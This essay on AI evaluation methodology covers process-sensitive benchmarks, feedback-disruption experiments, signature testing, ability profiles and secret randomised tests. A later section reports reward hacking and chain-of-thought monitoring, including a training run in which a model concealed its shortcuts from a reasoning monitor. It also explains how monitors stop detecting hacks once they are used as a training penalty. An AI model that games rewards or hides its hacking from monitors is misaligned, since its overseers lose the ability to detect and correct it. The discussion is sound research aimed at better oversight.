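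One could reply that the claim was about the network alone, without its harness. Premise 2 is then true, but the claim loses most of its importance, because people use these networks inside harnesses and make capability claims about the combined systems. Researchers have also built language models with recurrence. Millière and Rathkopf describe one that can process its internal state repeatedly before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds its top answer was "jars", and after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

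Recurrence probably matters for some purposes. In Vafa and colleagues' simplest test, which was to track a position on a short line, the transformer did worse on the probe than four types of network that carry an internal state from step to step. But those networks also did poorly in Othello, so recurrence alone was not enough for them to use the board.

### What Astra and the proofs show

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 is a much stronger example of learning through context. Astra had to find out what its actions did by trying them, and it usually needed fewer actions than a typical successful human player. Its behaviour improved in response to what the game did. To deny that this is a feedback loop, Kalaitzidis would need to explain what is missing.

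It is less clear how far the result extends beyond such games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes them as a fixed series of levels in which the player acts one step at a time. A designer sets the rules and goals in advance, and nothing happens between turns, so Astra never had to react while the situation was changing. In that respect, the "real-time" part of Kalaitzidis's claim is still untested.

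The games are also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. This makes learning much easier. If a button opens a door every time, the player can find that out by pressing it once. If the button instead worked either 80% or 60% of the time, the player would have to press it around 50 times to tell which with 95% accuracy. Learners in the real world often face this kind of uncertainty, and the rules may change before they have finished learning them.

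Marcus (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra builds them. But he thinks the key open question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended tasks. Kalaitzidis cites Marcus's earlier work to support the view that larger models only appear to be sufficient.

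The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against a ceiling on AI reasoning. Kalaitzidis wants tests of reasoning to distinguish valid inference in new structures from completing familiar patterns. A correct proof of a conjecture that had been open for decades is a series of valid inferences that nobody had put together before. The systems may have searched in a way no mathematician would, but by Millière and Rathkopf's standard this is no reason to call their reasoning approximate.

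The proofs are much weaker evidence about autonomous learning. Mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules, and the proofs came from new models that engineers had trained, not from the 2025 models improving by themselves through another year of practice. Dupoux and colleagues want to overcome this dependence on engineers, so their diagnosis could still be right despite the impressive results.

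The claim that a ceiling remains is testable only if its defenders name a task that systems with fixed weights will keep failing. Otherwise they could dismiss any success as approximate. A plausible candidate is a job that lasts for months and requires the model to learn a new skill and remember more than fits in its context. If fixed-weight systems levelled off on such a job while systems that update their weights kept improving, that would be good evidence of a limit, and an ordinary benchmark could reveal it.

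## Tests that can tell one process from another

A months-long job that only systems with changing weights could master would be a test designed around a process. Its designer first works out where systems with the process and systems without it should behave differently, and then tests them there. Kalaitzidis proposes a general method for designing such tests, called Epistematics, which has four steps:

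1. State the capability claim as researchers and the public use it.
2. Extract the theoretical assumptions behind the claim.
3. Derive what those assumptions require of the system and its environment.
4. Test whether the proposed benchmark can separate the capability from simpler imitations.

In natural language inference, for example, the claim is that a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another. This assumes that the answer depends on who did what to whom, and not only on which words occur, so a model with the ability must be able to answer differently when the same words appear in a different order. MNLI had very few sentence pairs that tested this, so it would have failed the fourth step, and a test set like HANS would have been an obvious remedy. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS without Epistematics, but Kalaitzidis wants researchers to go through this reasoning before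 they build a benchmark.

It is hard to show that anyone has done the second and third steps badly. Kalaitzidis expects independent researchers to derive similar requirements from the same claim, but treats any disagreement as a finding rather than a defect of the method. Two teams could therefore derive incompatible tests from Vygotsky's theory without either making a mistake. The method thus depends on the fourth step, where experiments can prove it wrong.

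### Five conditions for autonomous learning

Kalaitzidis applies the method to the proposal by Dupoux and colleagues and arrives at five conditions for a test of autonomous learning:

| What the tester wants to establish | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| The system learns during the test | Use conditions that earlier training could not have covered, and measure improvement |
| The improvement depends on feedback | Disrupt the feedback and measure the effect |
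| The ability survives a change of context | Vary the task, the environment and the social setting unpredictably |
| The system picks its own data and ways of learning | Compare it with a system whose choices somebody else controls |
| The ability extends beyond what the designers planned for | Use conditions that are new in kind, not fresh samples of the old kind |

Kalaitzidis suggests that large open-world video games could suit such tests, because a tester can change the rules, interrupt the feedback and compare the results with those of human players. But such a game would become another proxy if people started using it as a leaderboard.

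The condition about picking data should also require the tester to check that the system's own choices help it learn. Kalaitzidis would accept a difference from the externally controlled system as evidence, but a system that switched at random between ways of learning would also differ. The last condition needs a comparison with humans. Kalaitzidis regards success in familiar situations and failure in new ones as a sign of an approximate system, but people also fail when situations change enough, as many good drivers do on ice.

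Kalaitzidis describes the method's results as candidate criteria, not validated benchmarks, and leaves their testing to experiments. By Kalaitzidis's own standard, the framework should be rejected if its criteria cannot distinguish systems that have the mechanism from systems that only imitate it, or if they do so no better than standard benchmarks. To apply this standard, researchers need some systems whose process they already know, which they can build, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their measure of reward-seeking.

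Kalaitzidis also requires a test to predict behaviour in new conditions better than ordinary benchmarks do. This is a different standard from telling the two processes apart, and a test can meet one without the other. For example, a test might recognise David's unusual way of converting temperatures every time without improving predictions of his answers, because they are always right.

### What discriminative validity can mean

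The fourth step tests for what Kalaitzidis calls discriminative validity. A benchmark lacks it if a system without the target mechanism can pass, or if the benchmark cannot uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism.

Read strictly, this rules out every finite test of behaviour, because a table of stored responses could pass any of them, as Block's machine showed. For short tests, the table can be small. If a system makes ten moves and the game can respond to each in two ways, the table needs at most 1,023 stored moves to cover every possible game. If the game has no randomness and the programmer knows it in advance, one list of ten winning moves is enough.

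It is more useful to require that a pass be much likelier with the target process than without it:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | target process) / P(pass | no target process)

The odds that the system has the process, after a pass, are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the pass is no evidence.

Anna, who worked out the rule for sorting cards, and Ben, who memorised the deck, both passed the original quiz. The ratio of their probabilities of passing was about 1, so a pass didn't show which method someone had used. Suppose the tester instead gives each of them three practice cards from the new deck and then a quiz on ten other new cards, with nine correct answers needed to pass. If Anna gets each card right 95% of the time, her probability of passing is about 0.91. Ben has to guess, with a 50% chance of getting each card right, so his probability is 11/1,024, or about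 0.011. The ratio is now about 85. If the two methods were equally likely before the quiz, the probability that someone who passes used the rule is almost 99%.

The ratio depends on which alternatives the tester has considered. If Ben had secretly practised with the new deck, he would pass as easily as Anna. Anyone who claims that a test identifies a process should therefore name the rival processes the test rules out. Someone who thinks of another rival may have to run a new test.

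### Disrupting the feedback

A fairly simple experiment can test for Kalaitzidis's condition about feedback. AI researchers have an advantage here over people who study children or animals, because they can start many copies of an agent, each with the same weights and an empty context.

Each copy gets 200 practice moves in a game it has never played. It then plays a new level of the same game with normal feedback, and the tester counts the actions it needs. The copies differ only in how they practise:

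- With normal feedback, the copy sees the result of every move immediately.
- With delayed feedback, it sees each result three moves late.
- With scrambled feedback, it sees a screen from some unrelated point in the game.
- With no feedback, it sees only the opening screen.
- A control copy receives the moves and screens of the copy with normal feedback, but chooses no moves itself.

Practice and testing have to be separate. Kalaitzidis calls sensitivity to disruption necessary evidence of learning from feedback, but it isn't sufficient. Disruption would also hurt a system with nothing left to learn, because it still has to see the game to play it. Similarly, a thermostat with a broken thermometer stops working, although it never learned anything. If the tester restores normal feedback for the test, they can measure what the copy learned during practice.

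Suppose a player who understands the game needs 20 actions on the test level and a beginner needs 60. The following invented figures show roughly what each hypothesis predicts:

| Practice | Already knew the game | Searches blindly | Learns equally well by watching | Learns best by acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal feedback | 20 | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Delayed feedback | 20 | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Scrambled feedback | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
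| No feedback | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Same observations, no choice | 20 | 60 | 25 | 40 |

An agent that already knew the game does well whatever happens during practice. One that searches blindly may solve a practice level by chance, but this doesn't help it on a new one. The two kinds of learner improve only when the feedback matches the moves. Scrambled feedback could leave them worse off than beginners if they infer false rules from it. Delayed feedback tests how well they connect actions with later results. An agent that works out that the feedback arrives three moves late should recover most of its normal performance.

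If the control copy does as well as the copy it watches, the agent has still learned from feedback, but it didn't need to choose the actions. This would count against a claim that the agent has to act in order to learn. Its choices may still have been useful, because the control copy would benefit from them too. To test this, another copy could watch 200 random moves. If that copy learns less than the first control copy, this is evidence that the agent chooses informative moves.

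The test needs more than one game because luck affects how quickly any agent finds the solution. If the difference between acting and watching averages 15 actions, with a standard deviation of 30 across games, a tester needs about 32 games for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Every copy must also use the same harness, and that harness must not keep an undisturbed record of the game, because ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on what the harness preserved.

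Tablan and Taylor have already done parts of this experiment. They compared agents with and without a memory of past feedback, and the results are good evidence that the feedback caused the improvement. But an agent's performance can also depend on its observations in ways unrelated to learning, so psychologists often look at the pattern of its mistakes as well.

### Characteristic errors and limits

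Researchers who compare the minds of different species face the problem that several cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They contrast "success-testing", which records only whether a subject solved a problem, with signature testing, which focuses on errors, biases and other patterns in how a subject processes information.

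Different methods that give the same right answers often give different wrong ones, so mistakes can help identify the method. Clara's wrong answer for boiling water reveals her method, unlike her correct answer at 50°F.

In October 2026, *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues) applied this approach to AI agents. The agents completed ten psychology experiments in an ordinary web browser, with the same kind of stimuli and buttons that online participants get. Each experiment has a score for completion, one for accuracy compared with people (where accuracy makes sense) and one for behavioural signatures, which are patterns that people reliably show. For example, in the Stroop task, which is not one of the ten, people name the colour of the ink more slowly when the word spells a different colour.

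The researchers ran four inexpensive models ten times on each experiment, for a total of 400 sessions. Of these, 167 passed every completion check. Most of the others ended because the agent declared the experiment finished when it wasn't. A program that pressed random keys completed every session, so completion alone is not evidence of ability.

Agents that produced enough data showed some signatures almost always and others never:

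| Signature | Sessions that showed it, of those that could be tested |
|---|---|
| Cooperating after the other player cooperated | 100% |
| Preferring to save more people in a moral dilemma | 100% |
| Telling phishing from genuine emails better than chance | 90% |
| Recognising previously seen images better than chance | 0 of 25 |
| Staying longer at a food source when travel is costly | 0 of 32 |
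| Responding faster when movement on the screen is clearer | 0 of 21 |

In the "grid bandit" task, the player earns points by choosing tiles and can learn which parts of the grid give more points. In 44% of sessions, agents finished the task without favouring the tiles that looked best given their own earlier rewards. Recording only completion would not have revealed this.

Fernandez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of signature, so a missing one is not always a fault. They call a signature a capacity if good performance requires it, as with staying longer when travel takes more time or effort, and a bias if it departs from the best strategy or expresses a preference that no standard prescribes. Agents showed capacity signatures in 31% of testable cases and bias signatures in 66%. The average signature score therefore made them look more capable than they were.

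Neither a capacity signature nor a shared bias proves how an agent works. An agent can show a capacity signature by using any method that performs well. A language model could have picked up the preference for saving more people from human writing, without weighing the options as people do, so even a shared bias, which seems like better evidence of a human process, may not show one. A signature is most informative when the rival processes would produce different results and the system has had little chance to copy the pattern.

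The results also vary between runs. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the model scored zero on signatures in some sessions and above zero in others. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.656 on signatures, compared with 0.490 for the four cheaper ones in sessions with enough data, but Fernandez and colleagues ran it only once per task. No people have yet taken part in these versions of the experiments, so the human comparison relies on the original studies.

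### Clever Hans and the distracted dogs

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He was responding to small movements that his owner made without realising it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed this by testing Hans with questioners who did not know the answer. Hans usually got those questions wrong.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recommend such controls for AI. In their example, an image-recognition network may identify objects as accurately as people do, then fail when somebody changes the picture in a way people cannot see. They conclude that such networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. As with Hans, the tester removes the suspected cue, keeps everything else the same, and tests again.

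Fernandez and colleagues used a control of this type to check whether agents used the screenshots they were given. They repeated four of the experiments without screenshots, giving the model only the text of the page and a list of things it could click. Overall scores fell by 31% to 53%, and the fall was statistically significant in three of the four experiments, so the agents had evidently used the screenshots.

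Animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake and missed an ability that was there. In early experiments, dogs watched someone hide a reward in a container, move the container behind a screen and leave the reward there. The dogs often failed to find it, and researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the dogs had followed the container, which distracted them from the reward. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects still exist.

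Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in arithmetic. A language model receives numbers as tokens, which may group several digits together, and this makes a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 harder than it looks. Models did much better when researchers reduced this problem. The same caution applies to CogArena's result on moving dots. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a single screenshot contains no movement, so the zero probably reflects what the agents could see rather than how they make decisions.

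A tester therefore needs to remove suspicious cues to guard against giving a system too much credit, and to present the task in another format or measure the ability in several independent ways to guard against giving it too little. Neither control is standard in most benchmarks, which use one format for every system.

### Ability profiles

Another approach is to predict a system's performance on new tasks from a precise description of its abilities, without identifying the process it uses. The ADeLe Team published a method of this kind, ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), in *Nature* in 2026. It has 18 scales for abilities such as reasoning, attention and various kinds of knowledge, with written rules for judging how much of each ability a question demands. Researchers estimate a model's level on every scale from its answers to questions at different levels, then compare that profile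 with the demands of a new question.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a high jumper to explain why a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the difficulty of the task. If you know that an athlete can clear two metres, you can predict failure at three. Knowing that the athlete had cleared the bar in 85% of attempts would be much less useful, because you would not know how high the bar was.

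The team tested its predictions on 15 models and measured their accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The average was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and only slightly lower, about 0.80, for tasks the method had not seen, where it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

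The scales also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed the abilities the makers claimed to measure and the abilities the questions measured, then calculated how far the two lists overlapped. SciBench had the highest overlap, at 40%, because two of its five listed abilities appeared on both lists. Nine benchmarks, including one called "Reasoning", had no overlap.

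ADeLe starts with a fixed list of abilities, unlike the statistical methods that look for a general factor in scores. The paper argues that those methods depend too much on which models are in the sample. If every model has an ability, that ability can't explain differences between them, so the analysis will not find it. The drawback of a fixed list is that the researchers may have left something out.

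An AI model usually judges what each question demands, which might seem circular when other AI models then answer the questions. Prunty and colleagues reply that the judging model only applies rules written by human experts, and that its judgements agree well with the experts' own. A more important limitation is that the results are dated. The 15 models go no further than OpenAI's o1, and the team wants newer versions of ADeLe for the much stronger systems released since.

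These results make it harder for Kalaitzidis's framework to meet its own standard, because ADeLe already predicts fairly well without using information about the mechanism. But ADeLe's "unseen tasks" were questions from existing benchmarks. Kalaitzidis could reasonably reply that process matters most when conditions change much more, as in a factory with new machines. Comparing the framework directly with ADeLe in such conditions would be a fair test of the framework.

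### Looking inside

If several processes can produce the same behaviour, it seems natural to examine the system's internals. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that models that researchers offer as accounts of the brain should resemble it in their internal activity as well as their outputs. This requirement makes sense for claims about brains, but for claims about ability it would penalise systems that use a good method that differs from the brain's.

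Researchers have already used inspection to distinguish processes that they could not tell apart by score. For example, Liu and colleagues used it to distinguish their Newtonian network from the one that fitted ellipses.

As of December 2026, nobody can give a complete account of how a large language model produces its answers. Researchers can look inside the network for a particular quantity or concept, but they first have to decide what to look for, and if they don't find it, the network may only be representing it differently. Even if they find it, the network may not use it to produce the answer, so they have to change the internal value and see whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

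Outsiders often lack the access needed even for this. The leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, and some also hide the full written reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, could not read the reasoning behind Astra's best result. An independent tester may therefore have to rely on behaviour, while the developer has much better evidence.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a second model could catch reward hacking far more effectively when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. A weaker model could monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini.

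### When evidence about the process becomes a target

A developer who can detect a bad process will be tempted to train the model against it. But that training rewards the absence of detectable evidence, so the model can learn to remove the evidence while keeping the process.

Something like this happened at Google in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out the passage describing it in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A penalty for reward hacking had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

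Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If shortcuts grew by 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who monitored the model by counting hacking-related words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

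The penalty probably caused the change in wording. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. The evidence that it took more shortcuts is less direct, since features associated with hacking can also occur in honest solutions. Google's finding comes from one small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

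*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that any monitor used as a penalty, not only one that reads written reasoning, can stop detecting hacks later in training, because it makes mistakes and the training rewards whatever it misses. The paper instead proposes directing what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters and deleting these after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented even some hacks that the monitors could not detect.

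The feedback experiment could fail in the same way. If developers trained agents to do badly whenever the feedback was scrambled, the agents would produce the expected result without learning anything from normal feedback. A tester would notice this only if the test also checked whether normal practice helped the agents on a new level. Process tests stay informative longer if developers don't train on them and can't predict exactly which disruption will come next.

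### Hidden and randomised tests

In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues study how secrecy changes a developer's incentives. In their mathematical model, an evaluator announces how it will test, a developer trains an AI model to get the best expected score, and the evaluator then publishes the result. The evaluator wants the AI model to perform well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks.

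If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out any tasks. Drawing a task at random from a secret set can be better.

Suppose 60% of a model's users write in English and 40% in Swahili, but the evaluator has only English tests. If the evaluator publishes the tests, the developer concentrates on English. If it keeps them secret, the developer may think some tests are in Swahili and train for both languages. Secrecy can therefore encourage the developer to improve an ability that the evaluator cannot measure.

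This works only as well as the developer's guess about the test. With one randomly drawn task, Truong and colleagues prove that

loss to society ≤ 4 × B × distance between the developer's guess and what matters

Here B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. If the developer expects 70% English and 30% Swahili, the distance is 0.1, so on tasks scored from 0 to 1 the loss is at most 0.4. The real loss may be far smaller, but the formula still shows that secrecy helps most when the developer has a good idea of what people need.

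Each round of testing also reveals part of the secret to the developer. A test with only one task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator will want to use more. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the random error, but it also shows the developer four times as much of the test in each round. In one version of the model with 400 possible tasks, the upper limit on society's loss reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds of 8 tasks, or after 13 rounds of 32 tasks.

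Replacing the questions does not solve this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* distinguishes the ability a test is meant to measure, the process that generates its questions, and the particular questions it contains. New questions stop a developer from training on the old ones, but if they all come from the same source, the developer gradually learns what that source produces. This is how practice on ARC-like puzzles could help with unpublished ones.

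Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep changing the kinds of task they use, guided by user complaints, incident reports and audits of what the test leaves out. In a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, the developer kept drifting further from society's interests when the evaluator never corrected its test. With regular corrections, the gap grew at first and then shrank. Real evaluators may struggle to keep up. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

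Making a test broad and secret affects which tasks a developer works on, not how the resulting system solves them, so a system could still do well by a process that nobody intended. But a tester can also keep the choice of disruption secret, for example by deciding at random whether to delay an agent's feedback, scramble it or change the rules, so that the agent can't prepare for a particular one.

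Secrecy makes a test harder to check. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. A developer with a poor score can't show that the questions were faulty, and the public can't tell whether the evaluator treated every company alike. OpenAI found broken problems in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. Similar faults in a secret benchmark might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

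Stanford AIMS Lab suggests publishing a definition of the ability and some example tests while keeping the real questions and the way of generating them private. The ARC Prize Foundation does something similar with its 25 public games. An evaluator could also show the private questions to independent auditors and publish them once it has stopped using them. Anyone could then look for mistakes, but people would already have relied on the scores.
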